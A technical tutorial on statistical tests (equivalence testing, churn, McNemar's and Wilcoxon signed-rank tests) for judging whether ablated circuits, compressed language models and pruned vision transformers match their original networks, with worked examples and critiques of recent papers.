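A circuit can beat random circuits without matching the model. One that reproduces 40% of the model's behaviour will beat 100 random circuits that reproduce 5%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how language models pick up labels from examples in the prompt, reports a real case. Under resample ablation, the circuit on its own scored 0.28 below the intact model's 0.55, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.50 for the shortfall. A random set of about as many heads from the same layers fell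 short by 0.65. The circuit clearly did better than the random set but worse than the model. Under a different ablation, a random set of heads and an empty set each did no worse than the circuit, so even the claim that the circuit beats random heads holds only for a particular kind of ablation.

A circuit can also beat random circuits without being unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five models. Circuits from the same model had different edges but appeared to carry out the same computation.

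### Removing the circuit, or parts of it

The null hypothesis of the independence test is that, once researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. Of the four circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed. Its pass has the same weakness as a pass on the sign test, because both are failures to reject the null hypothesis.

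A milder test, partial necessity, compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size. All four circuits did significantly more damage than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the whole model instead, the docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage. Under resample ablation, but not zero ablation, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or the greater-than circuit. They concluded that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit by.

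The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges in the circuit. Shi and colleagues remove one edge at a time and measure the average absolute change in score. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the same change. They assume that random additions are useless, so removing a useful edge should change the score more than at least 90% of the comparison removals do. The null hypothesis is that the edge meets this threshold. If they reject it after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges, they mark the edge as unnecessary.

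The paper reports contradictory results for the docstring circuit. The circuit passes in the results table and the main text, but according to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. A note on the web page for *Circuitry*, the Blei Lab software that accompanies the paper, says that some results changed after an earlier workshop version, when the team rewrote the code and began to count edges differently. One of the two results may be left over from that version, but the note does not mention the docstring circuit, so this is a guess.

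Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges together, and those results are safer to rely on. The greater-than circuit stayed equally faithful after losing about half its edges, and the IOI circuit could lose about a fifth. Even the docstring circuit could lose a few without any effect. Shi and colleagues explain that random edges in that small model had almost no effect, so an edge could pass as necessary while contributing very little.

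## Compressed language models: testing equivalence within a declared margin

Passing Shi and colleagues' sign test is weak evidence that an ablated network matches the original, because a match is the test's null hypothesis. An equivalence test uses a mismatch as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence of a match. Statisticians developed equivalence tests to compare drugs, and researchers have recently applied them to language model compression, which closely resembles ablation.

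Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run. They use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits (often 4 instead of 16), or pruning, which sets some weights to zero. They then offer the compressed network as a substitute for the original, usually with a phrase such as "negligible degradation" and two benchmark scores a fraction of a percentage point apart. Both networks answer the same questions, so the scores are paired, as in ablation experiments. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, treats such phrases as equivalence claims. Supporting an equivalence claim requires a margin declared in advance, a test against that margin and enough questions.

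### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test, TOST, has two null hypotheses. If δ is the true mean paired difference and m the margin, they are

- δ ≤ −m: the altered network is worse by at least the margin
- δ ≥ m: the altered network is better by at least the margin

and the test statistics are

t₁ = (mean difference + m) / SE

t₂ = (m − mean difference) / SE

where SE is the standard error of the mean difference. Each is an ordinary one-sided t statistic, measured from one end of the margin instead of from zero. The researcher can claim a match only after rejecting both null hypotheses, so the larger of the two p-values is the result of the whole test.

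The ten paired differences from the first section have a mean of −0.063 logits and a standard error of 0.047. They give these results:

| Margin | p for "worse by at least m" | p for "better by at least m" | TOST p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0015 | below 0.001 | 0.0015 | match |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.22 | undecided |

An ordinary t test of zero difference gives p = 0.21, so it does not detect a significant difference. The data support the claim that the average change is smaller than 0.25 logits, but with a margin of 0.10 logits they support neither a match nor a difference.

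A confidence interval gives the same results as TOST. With ten pairs, a one-sided t test at the 5% level rejects δ ≤ −m when the mean minus 1.83 standard errors is above −m. The other test rejects when the mean plus 1.83 standard errors is below m. Each limit cuts off 5% in one tail, so together they form a 90% interval, here −0.148 to 0.022. The networks match at the 5% level if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This interval lies inside ±0.25 but extends below −0.10, so it does not fit inside ±0.10. Using a 95% interval would make TOST a test at the 2.5% level.

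TOST runs two tests at the 5% level but needs no correction for multiple testing, because the researcher must reject both null hypotheses to claim a match. A correction is necessary when any one of several rejections is enough to make the claim, since each extra test then adds another chance of a false positive. If the networks differ by the margin or more, one of TOST's two null hypotheses is true, and the researcher can wrongly claim a match only by rejecting it. The chance of this is at most 5%, and having to reject the other hypothesis as well cannot raise it.

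The t-test version of TOST assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, or that there are enough of them for their mean to be roughly normal. This assumption matters with only ten prompts, and a rank-based form of TOST exists for such cases.

### Where the test came from

Schuirmann's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, established the procedure. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, wanted to know when two formulations of a drug deliver the same average amount to the body. At the time, companies commonly tested for a difference at the 0.05 level. They declared the products equivalent if the result was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin.

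This "power approach" can penalise precision, although it sounds sensible and a careful machine-learning researcher might well reinvent it. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The power approach declares equivalence when the standard error is 6 but not when it is 2, because the difference is then statistically significant. TOST leads to the opposite and more reasonable conclusions, since the upper limit of the 90% interval is about 20.9 in the first case, just outside the margin, and 13.6 in the second.

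The power approach also has no fixed error rate. Its maximum chance of declaring inequivalent products equivalent was about 6% in a small study and 9.6% in a larger one, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. With TOST, this chance never exceeds the level chosen for the one-sided tests.

Schuirmann also considered an alternative to TOST whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. If these are 0.44 and 0.40, neither one-sided test comes close to rejecting its null hypothesis, and TOST gives p = 0.44. The alternative gives p = 0.04, which would lead to a conclusion of equivalence at the 0.05 level.

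This strictness makes it hard for small studies to pass. In Schuirmann's curves, two truly identical products have less than a 25% chance of passing when the margin is only twice the standard error. In the running example, the 0.10 margin is only slightly larger, at 2.15 standard errors, so even a perfect circuit would be expected to fail with prompts this variable. If the margin is smaller than about 1.8 standard errors, a set of ten prompts cannot pass, whatever its mean.

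Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017) introduced psychologists to the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure and provided a spreadsheet and software for it. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly all of which relied on a non-significant result. TOST is the most common equivalence test, though *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that it is not the most powerful.

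### Churn beneath a small change in accuracy

Benchmarks usually mark each answer right or wrong, so the paired difference between two models' scores on an item can only be −1, 0 or +1. The average of these differences is the net change in accuracy. Churn, the share of items that exactly one model gets right, can be much larger than the net change, because losses on some items cancel gains on others in the average.

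Singh measured churn and net change in public records of individual answers, covering 1,707 combinations of a task and a pair of models. The models had from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change was 2.2 percentage points, a ratio of about 5.4. In 145 combinations, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but only 17 of these had no churn, and the median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a compressed 7-billion-parameter model answered 198 geography questions. It got 34 wrong that the original had got right and 34 right that the original had got wrong, so a third of the items changed while accuracy stayed the same.

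The factor of five between churn and net change depends partly on the length of the test. As the number of items grows, churn levels off, while the random part of the net change keeps shrinking. With 12% churn, 150 items and no true change in accuracy, chance alone would give a typical net change of about 1.9 points, close to the median Singh observed. Many of the 1,707 combinations have few items, so a good part of the median net change may be noise. The same models could have a much higher ratio on longer tests.

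Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two ways of storing a model in 4 bits. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and he gave them identical samples, drawing a new one for each of five random seeds. On 1,000 grade-school maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ, a gap of 0.58 points. The churn, or share of items that only one version got right, was 17.66%, made up of 9.12% for GPTQ and 8.54% for AWQ.

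Which method scored higher also depended on the seed. GPTQ was ahead by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points with four of the text samples and behind by 2.3 with the fifth. Across four models and two benchmarks, the better method changed with the seed in five of eight combinations. A test that treats only the questions as random leaves out this variation. If a researcher compresses a model once, or ablates a circuit with one random draw of replacement prompts, the result applies only to that draw.

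Churn should be compared with a baseline, because evaluation settings alone can cause it. When Singh changed the settings on an unmodified model, for example by removing the chat format or using a stricter rule for extracting the final answer, correctness changed on between 21% and 45.5% of the items, which is comparable to the effect of quantizing the same model. In an earlier run on 1,000 problems, changing the extraction rule raised the model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. Before comparing two networks, a researcher should at least make sure that the same code scores both.

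### A difference test on the same data

The usual test for paired right-or-wrong scores is McNemar's, which in its exact form is the sign test with ties dropped. For the geography questions, that leaves 34 losses and 34 gains, so p = 1, correctly indicating no evidence that either model is better. But the 90% interval for the change in accuracy extends nearly 7 points either side of zero, which is far too wide to establish a match within 2 points.

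Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of McNemar's test to detect compressed models that have lost accuracy. They report that it can flag an observed drop of only 0.3%. That sensitivity is useful when any drop would be a fault. They suggest testing new low-level code meant to speed up a model without changing its accuracy, where a significant drop indicates a bug. However, a non-significant result doesn't show that the compressed model is equivalent to the original, and a significant one may reflect a loss too small to matter.

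Singh ran both McNemar's test and TOST on the public records, with a margin of 2 points. The older records are community compressions of models from 2023, and the newer ones are one vendor's compressions of Llama 3.1. His totals imply the following split:

| Result | Community compressions | Vendor compressions |
|---|---|---|
| Match, no difference detected | 60 (4.3%) | 50 (16.2%) |
| Match, difference detected | 8 (0.6%) | 3 (1.0%) |
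| Difference detected, no match | 363 (26.0%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

Treating "no significant difference" as "equivalent" would have meant accepting 1,317 of these comparisons, but the data support equivalence at this margin for only 110 of them. The newer compressions change the models much less, with about a third of the churn, yet a larger share of their comparisons is undecided because smaller changes are harder to detect and the tests were still too short to confirm a match in most cases.

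Results like those in the second row of the table are rare here because they require precise data, but they are more common elsewhere. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compares each of 12 models with itself across the two languages. On 900 matched puzzles per model, McNemar's test found a difference for four models, the largest being 4.8 points, while TOST found all 12 equivalent within 10 points. Both results are right, but the equivalence result depends on a generous margin. With a margin of 4 points, a model with an observed gap of 4.8 would fail the equivalence test regardless of the number of puzzles.

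Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found the same combination when they compared trained networks directly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained five variants of the router with three random seeds each and compared their average prediction loss, using a margin of 0.03. Six of the ten pairs of variants differed detectably, but all ten passed TOST. As a comparison that ought to fail, they included a standard router with over five times as many routing parameters, which differed from the best of the five variants by 0.033, just outside the margin. Such a control is worth copying in ablation studies because it shows that the measurement can distinguish networks.

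All ten comparisons passed, but at least one was close. The largest difference between two variants was 0.023, and the typical interval extended about 0.008 either side, enough to reach the edge of the margin. The intervals came from resampling batches of validation text, so they do not cover the variation between training runs, and two runs of the same variant differed by 0.013. The test therefore gives good evidence about the particular networks it compared, but weaker evidence about the router designs.

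### How many items a match requires

Churn also determines how many items an equivalence test on right-or-wrong scores needs. Write d for the paired difference on one item. Since d is −1, 0 or +1, its square is 1 when exactly one model is right and 0 otherwise, so the average of d² is the churn, c. The variance of d is therefore

Var(d) = c − δ²

When δ is a point or two, δ² is negligible and the variance nearly equals the churn, c. With n items, the standard error of the net change is therefore about √(c/n). For GPTQ and AWQ, this is √(0.1766/1,000), or 1.33 points. An unpaired analysis, which uses the spread of each model's own scores, would have given 1.96 points.

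Now suppose the two networks have exactly the same true accuracy. In a large sample, TOST declares a match when the observed change lies between −m + 1.645 SE and m − 1.645 SE. To have 80% power, 80% of experiments must land in that window, with 10% missing at each end. A normal distribution has 10% of its probability beyond 1.282 standard errors on each side, so m has to equal (1.645 + 1.282) SE. Solving for n gives

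n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · c / m² ≈ 8.56 · c / m²

Singh's sample-size formula for TOST uses 0.842 where Lakens's uses 1.282, the z-score for half the permitted failure rate. With 0.842, 20% of experiments fail the test at each end of the margin, so 40% fail overall. In Appendix E.1, Singh correctly explains why the first z-score in the formula is 1.645 and not 1.96, but he leaves the second at the value for a single test. For GPTQ and AWQ with a margin of 2 points, he calculates that 2,730 items are enough for 80% power. That many items give about 60%, and 80% requires about 3,780.

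Singh's software already had a sample-size function for difference tests, which uses 1.96 + 0.842. He rejected it because it would have made every requirement about 27% larger. The correct requirements are 38.5% larger than the ones he published, so the rejected function would have been more accurate.

The correction applies equally to every benchmark in his tables. For a margin of 2 points and the median churn on each, the requirements become:

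| Benchmark | Median churn | Items in Singh's table | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All benchmarks pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

Singh's comparisons between benchmarks still hold. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changes fewer of its answers between right and wrong. Halving the margin still quadruples the number of items required, and pairing still reduces it about fourfold in the pooled data. The formula does not affect the counts of matches and differences in the public records, because those come from tests on actual answers.

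Certifying a match within the margin takes slightly more items than detecting a difference as large as the margin, not fewer, as he warns. The multiplier is 8.56 for TOST and 7.85 for a difference test, the latter as in Miller's formula in the first section. Lakens also says that certifying a match takes slightly more data.

All these figures assume a true difference of zero, which is the easiest case. If GPTQ really is better than AWQ by the observed 0.58 points, the nearer end of the margin is only 1.42 points away, and the number of items needed rises to about 5,400. If the true gap is 1 point, it rises to about 10,900. With the experiment's 1,000 items, the 90% interval for a single pair of models with this much churn would extend 2.2 points either side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a margin of 2 even if the observed gap were zero. Singh's 95% interval for the average over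 five seeds runs from −2.24 to 1.34. He rightly doesn't draw a TOST conclusion from it, since TOST needs the 90% interval.

The same calculation applies to logit differences, with the variance of the paired differences in place of churn. In the running example that variance is 0.0216, so a perfect match would need about 20 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing at a margin of 0.10, a modest number for an ablation study. But a researcher has to estimate the variance from a pilot run, and ten prompts give only a rough estimate.

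TOST can also be unreliable on small samples of right-or-wrong scores. Suppose an ablated network and the original agree on all 100 items. The observed churn is zero, so the estimated standard error is zero too, and TOST passes at any margin. But a true churn of 2.9% would produce no disagreements in 100 items about 5% of the time. If all the churn were losses, the ablated network could pass despite being nearly 3 points worse. When disagreements are this rare, a researcher needs an exact method or more items.

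### What published claims offer as evidence

Singh also audited 17 published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original, taken from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. One did not meet his inclusion rule. None of the other 16 had a numerical margin declared in advance. Ten had no number attached, and six came with a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None was published with the individual answers for the tasks in question, so an outsider could not compute the churn or run a paired test. Releasing these answers would be easy, since those for a benchmark of a few thousand items fit in a few megabytes.

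Singh could not assess five of the 16 in his framework, usually because the source left out a basic number such as the sample size or the original model's score. For the other 11, he applied a margin of 2 points and estimated the missing churn from similar compressions in the public records. By his formula, all had enough items except the paper that introduced GPTQ, which had 1,838 and needed 2,010. He treated this case as unsettled because the requirement fell to 1,364 when he used the lower quartile of churn instead of the median.

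With the corrected formula, the GPTQ paper would need about 2,780 items at the median churn and 1,890 at the lower quartile. Its evaluation is too small across the whole range he considered, though only slightly at the lower quartile. The other ten still have enough items, even at the upper quartile. The shortfall does not make the GPTQ paper's claim false, and if the true churn was below about 8.6%, its evaluation was large enough.

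Having enough items means that a test would have had a good chance of confirming a match if there was one. The ten claims could still fail that test. Someone has to run it, and only the original publishers can, because others don't have the individual answers.

### "No worse" and "the same"

A claim of "negligible degradation" rules out only a meaningful drop in score, so a compressed model that scores 3 points higher than the original still satisfies it. Supporting the claim requires only one of the two tests in TOST, the one with null hypothesis δ ≤ −m, which is called a non-inferiority test. The model passes at the 5% level when the lower end of the 90% interval for δ is above −m, regardless of the upper end.

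A non-inferiority test resembles the one-sided test that Kübler and colleagues use, but the burden of proof is reversed. Their null hypothesis is that the model has not become worse, while the non-inferiority test's null hypothesis is that it has become worse by at least the margin.

For the ten paired differences, non-inferiority and equivalence tests give the same p-values, 0.0015 at a margin of 0.25 and 0.22 at 0.10. The average change is a loss, so the lower end of the margin determines the p-value in both tests. If the sign of every difference were reversed, the mean would be +0.063 and the 90% interval −0.022 to 0.148. The non-inferiority test would then show that the ablated network is no more than 0.10 worse than the original (p = 0.003), but TOST would still not establish equivalence within that margin (p = 0.22).

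Non-inferiority also requires a smaller sample than equivalence, because the test can fail at only one end of the margin. The normal quantile for 80% power is therefore 0.842 and the multiplier is 6.18, which gives exactly Singh's sample sizes. Assuming no true difference, those sizes are correct for the claim that a compressed model is no more than 2 points worse, but too small for his claim that it is within 2 points in either direction. His original verdict on the GPTQ paper also holds if it is read as a one-sided claim.

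The direction of the test has to come from the claim, not from the data. Lakens gives the example of a study reporting that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. A replication found almost no difference. Because the original prediction had only one direction, it would have been enough for the replicators to test whether the effect was smaller than the upper limit. A researcher who drops one end of the margin after seeing the test fail there no longer has a 5% error rate.

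A non-inferiority test is not enough to support a claim that a circuit explains a network, because it ignores gains in the score. When Miller and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit by its edges, it recovered nearly 150% of the original logit difference, which would pass any non-inferiority test given enough prompts. Ablating the Negative Name Movers would also pass, because it raises the score by more than two logits, yet it plainly changes what the network does. Somebody who prunes a model to save money can accept such gains, but a claim that the remaining parts reproduce the original's behaviour needs both one-sided tests. If gains matter less than losses but still matter, the two ends of the margin can be different distances from zero, as Lakens notes.

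## Vision transformers with layers removed: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The sign test ignores the size of each difference, while the t-test version of TOST compares averages, which a few extreme prompts can shift substantially. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the differences by size and uses the ranks instead of the sizes. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, used it as both a difference test and an equivalence test on image classifiers with up to 12 layers removed.

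### Ranking the differences

The test ranks the paired differences by absolute size, giving rank 1 to the smallest, and then adds up the ranks of the positive and the negative differences separately. For the ten paired differences from the first section, the ranks are:

| Size | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | − |
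| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The positive ranks are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which total 16. The negative ranks total 39, and together they make 55.

Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric around zero, so each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative. Ten ranks have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs. In 141 of these the positive ranks total 16 or less, and in another 141 they total 39 or more, so the exact two-sided p-value is 282/1,024, or 0.275. The test does not detect a difference. On the same data, the sign test gave a p-value of 0.75 and the t test gave 0.21.

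If the differences are normally distributed, the signed-rank test loses little efficiency by discarding their sizes. Its efficiency relative to the t test is 3/π, or 0.955, according to *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017), so it needs about 105 prompts where the t test needs 100. With heavy tails, it does better than the t test. Its efficiency relative to the sign test is 3/2 for only some distributions, including the normal, although the same paper gives that figure "for all distributions". For a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the ratio is 3/4, so the sign test is the better choice.

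### The pseudomedian and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The rank totals give a p-value but don't measure how large the change is. The corresponding estimate of its size is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate. To compute it, we average the two differences for every pair of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself, and take the median of those averages. Ten prompts give 55 averages, and their median is −0.065 logits. The median of the ten differences happens to be −0.065 too, and their mean is −0.063.

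Sixteen of the 55 averages are positive, matching the positive rank total. The two numbers are always equal when there are no zeros or ties, so the signed-rank test effectively checks whether positive and negative averages are in balance.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is an estimate of the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two differences drawn at random from the whole population of prompts. The pseudomedian equals both the mean and the median if the distribution is symmetric, but all three can differ if it is skewed. For example, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 has a median of 0.69 and a pseudomedian of 0.84.

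The same averages give a confidence interval. With ten prompts, dropping the 10 lowest and 10 highest averages leaves a range from −0.15 to 0.035. Its exact confidence level is 91.6%, because rank totals are whole numbers and no cutoff gives exactly 90%. The t interval was slightly narrower, from −0.148 to 0.022.

### Shifting the data by the margin

To turn the signed-rank test into an equivalence test, a researcher shifts the differences by the margin and runs the test once in each direction. To test the null hypothesis that the ablated network is worse by at least 0.25 logits, the researcher adds 0.25 to every difference. Only one value, −0.06, stays negative, with rank 2. In 3 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns, the ranks of the negative values sum to 2 or less, so p = 0.003. To test the null hypothesis that the ablated network is better by at least 0.25 logits, the researcher subtracts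 0.25 from every difference. Every value is then negative, so p = 0.001. As in any TOST, the larger p-value, here 0.003, is the p-value for the equivalence test.

| Margin | p for "worse by at least m" | p for "better by at least m" | Rank TOST p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | match |
| 0.10 | 0.246 | 0.005 | 0.246 | undecided |

With the narrower margin of 0.10, four shifted values are negative and their ranks total 20, which is far from unusual. The data therefore show neither a difference (p = 0.275) nor a match (p = 0.246), the same conclusion as in the t-test version.

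The ranking has to come after the shift. Wei, Chen and Stinis (2025), in *Efficient Transformer-Inspired Variants of Physics-Informed Deep Operator Networks*, used a rank TOST to compare neural networks that solve differential equations, but the procedure they describe ranks the original differences and uses the shift only to assign signs. On the ten differences, that procedure gives p-values of 0.042 and 0.72 instead of 0.003 and 0.246. Their procedure makes a match harder to show, so if their code follows their text, their findings of equivalence should still hold.

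A bigger problem is that when TOST does not establish equivalence, Wei and colleagues assume that the difference lies outside the margin and name the better network. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes shallow-water waves, the median difference in error was −0.015 percentage points, well inside the margin of 0.04. One of the two tests gave p = 0.82, so they recorded the networks as not equivalent. But the same test run in the opposite direction would give about 0.18, so the data did not show a difference beyond the margin either, and the result should have been recorded as inconclusive.

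### Forty-eight comparisons of pruned networks

A vision transformer processes an image as a grid of patches, much as a language model processes a sequence of tokens. Each of its blocks contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. Viespoli and Nanni ran 512 images through each network and measured how similar each part's input and output were. They then removed the parts that changed their input least. Since the residual stream carries the input past a missing part, removing a part amounts to zero ablation.

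The experiments covered ViT-Base (12 blocks), DINOv3 and SwinV2 (24 each), and DINOv2 (40). Each network had four kinds of removal: whole blocks, attention sublayers only, MLP sublayers only, and the lowest-scoring sublayers of either type in a joint ranking. Removing 4, 8 or 12 of each kind gave 48 comparisons across the four networks. Each comparison used accuracy on 12 image datasets, including bark, insect pests, tissue samples and plankton. The paired difference for each dataset was the pruned network's accuracy minus the original's.

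For every data set, Viespoli and Nanni replaced the network's final layer, or head, with a new linear classifier and trained it for five epochs (passes through the training data), leaving the rest of the network frozen. They did the same for the unpruned networks, so the comparison is fair, but a new head can compensate for some of the damage from pruning. Without any retraining, removing four blocks from ViT-Base lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 80.3% to 3.3%. With new heads, the same removal lowered its average accuracy over the 12 data sets only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The two results come from different images, but a gap that large suggests that most of the useful information was still there and the old head could no longer use it. A match in this study therefore means that the pruned network is an equally good basis for a new classifier, which is a weaker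 claim than that it behaves like the original.

Viespoli and Nanni set a margin of 2 percentage points before the analysis. They called a pruned network equivalent if it passed the rank TOST at the 0.05 level. Otherwise they called it superior or inferior if its 90% interval lay entirely on one side of zero and the difference test was significant after a Holm correction for multiple tests. The rest were inconclusive.

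| Network | Equivalent | Superior | Inferior | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| SwinV2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| DINOv3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| ViT-Base | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| All 48 comparisons | 12 | 6 | 16 | 14 |
| Without duplicates | 8 | 6 | 15 | 12 |

The last row is included because the joint ranking selected the same sublayers as one of the single-type methods in seven cases. The tests covered only 41 different pruned networks, and the results for 12 of them remained inconclusive.

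A difference test alone would not have shown these distinctions. The adjusted p-value was 1.000 whether DINOv2 lost 4, 8 or 12 whole blocks, but the 90% intervals were −0.25 to 0.17 points, −0.94 to 0.61, and −3.58 to 1.43, respectively. Only the first two fit inside the margin, so the network missing 12 blocks may have lost more than the tolerance. Viespoli and Nanni warn against approving a network because of a high p-value.

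SwinV2 with four MLP sublayers removed was significantly better than the original (p = 0.010) but also equivalent to it, because its interval, 0.34 to 1.85, lay within the 2-point margin. "Inferior" means worse than the original, but not necessarily by more than 2 points. For example, DINOv3 with four MLP sublayers removed was inferior with an interval from −5.94 to −1.35, so its typical loss could still be within the margin.

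ViT-Base with eight blocks removed has the least helpful label. It was classed as inconclusive because its adjusted p-value was 0.054, though the unadjusted value was about 0.027. Its Hodges–Lehmann estimate was a loss of 13.1 points, and the whole interval, from −23.2 to −5.3, lies beyond the margin. A researcher who had to choose between "match" and "mismatch" would be right to choose mismatch.

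### When the differences are not symmetric

Counting sign patterns works only if losses and gains of each size are equally common when the null hypothesis is true. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, notes that the test is miscalibrated without this symmetry. Strict users would have to test for symmetry first, and a non-significant result would not prove symmetry. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026), which is about research on search engines and similar systems, objects that without symmetry the test detects only asymmetry in the differences, not a difference between systems. It adds that the test concerns the median, not the mean. When the distribution is skewed, the test strictly concerns the pseudomedian.

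Ablation can easily produce skewed differences, because a component may matter on only a few prompts. Suppose 95 of 100 prompts change by less than 0.05 logits, with gains and losses in balance, and the other five lose 6 logits each. On those five, the odds of the right name fall by a factor of about 400. The mean falls by 0.3 logits, but the median hardly moves. The five large losses take ranks 96 to 100, as they would if each were only 0.06 logits, so the signed-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.40.

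The rank TOST does worse. With a margin of 0.10, the ablated network passes as a match with a p-value far below 0.001, although the average loss is three times the margin. It would not pass the t-test version, because the 90% t interval for the mean runs from −0.52 to −0.08. The rank-based result is true of the typical prompt, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the ablated component mattered.

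Adding more prompts does not fix this if failures are rare enough. In a sample of n prompts, even the largest difference gets a rank of at most n. The signed-rank test therefore needs roughly 1.1 × √n failures, however severe, before it can be expected to reject. That is about 12 failures in 100 prompts, or 113 in 10,000. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) proves more generally that the test becomes powerless if the number of affected cases grows more slowly than √n.

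*Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* (2013) finds that the signed-rank test can have more power than the t test when only a fraction of cases respond to a treatment and the expected effect is small. With values estimated from a brain-imaging data set, the signed-rank test was about five times as efficient.

Skew can also cause false alarms about the mean. If 80 prompts gain about 0.1 logits and 20 lose about 0.4, the mean change is zero, but the signed-rank test gives p ≈ 0.014 for a gain because the pseudomedian is positive.

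In the pruning study, DINOv2 improved when it lost MLP sublayers, but the gains were clearly skewed. With eight sublayers removed, accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 points, while the Hodges–Lehmann estimate was only 1.2. Two small data sets account for most of the average. On one, a set of 300 breast-cancer images, accuracy rose from 41.67% to 85.00%, because the unpruned network's new head had failed to train in five epochs and put every image in the same class. On the other, which contains insect pests, it rose from 86.05% to 97.63%. The other ten data sets gained about 1.1 points on average. Using ranks helped here because they limit the influence of extreme values, and the largest difference came from a training failure that had little to do with the missing layers. Viespoli and Nanni repeated the test without the cancer images, and the improvement was still significant (p = 0.006).

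A researcher has to find out why a difference is extreme before deciding whether to limit its influence. If five prompts lose 6 logits, using ranks reduces the distortion when the cause is a bug in the scoring code, but it obscures a real finding when the ablated component handles exactly those prompts.

### Exact zeros

The test also needs a rule for prompts on which the difference is zero. Wilcoxon dropped them, and *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* notes that software still does so by default. John Pratt proposed the main alternative in 1959. As *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes it, the zeros stay in the ranking and raise the ranks of the other differences, but don't count toward either total.

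How the test handles zero differences rarely matters for logits, which almost never tie exactly, but it can matter a great deal for generated text. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether language models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. The experiment edited a model's internal state and measured the effect on the explanation it then wrote. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an edit that changed none of these choices produced exactly the same text. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measured effects were exactly zero. For two larger models, the counts were 2,975 of 2,988 and 1,987 of 2,010.

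Eftekharizadeh analysed these data by bootstrap, but they make a good test of the two rules. Dropping the zeros leaves 38 differences with ranks 1 to 38. Under Pratt's method, the same differences have ranks 1,127 to 1,164. The highest rank is now only 3% larger than the lowest, so the sizes hardly count and the result is close to a sign test. Two invented patterns show how far apart the rules can be:

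| The 38 non-zero differences | p, zeros dropped | p, Pratt's method |
|---|---|---|
| 19 losses, all larger than the 19 gains | 0.009 | 0.96 |
| 27 losses, all smaller than the 11 gains | 0.91 | 0.011 |

*Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) reports that the two methods differ only slightly in ordinary use, which is reasonable when there are few zeros. When nearly all the data are zeros, a researcher should choose the method in advance and report it. The reference distribution also matters. The paper compares Pratt's statistic with a normal distribution that depends only on the total number of pairs. With 1,126 zeros, that comparison would give p ≈ 0.06 even if all 38 nonzero differences were losses, whereas a calculation that accounts for the zeros would strongly reject the null hypothesis.

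As in the sign test with ties dropped, neither rule counts a zero as evidence of a match. The rank TOST does count zeros, since adding the margin makes them positive. But a zero in the text may only mean that the measurement is too coarse. Eftekharizadeh warns that an interval from 0 to 0 is not evidence of equivalence here, and judges equivalence only from next-token probabilities, which respond to much smaller changes.

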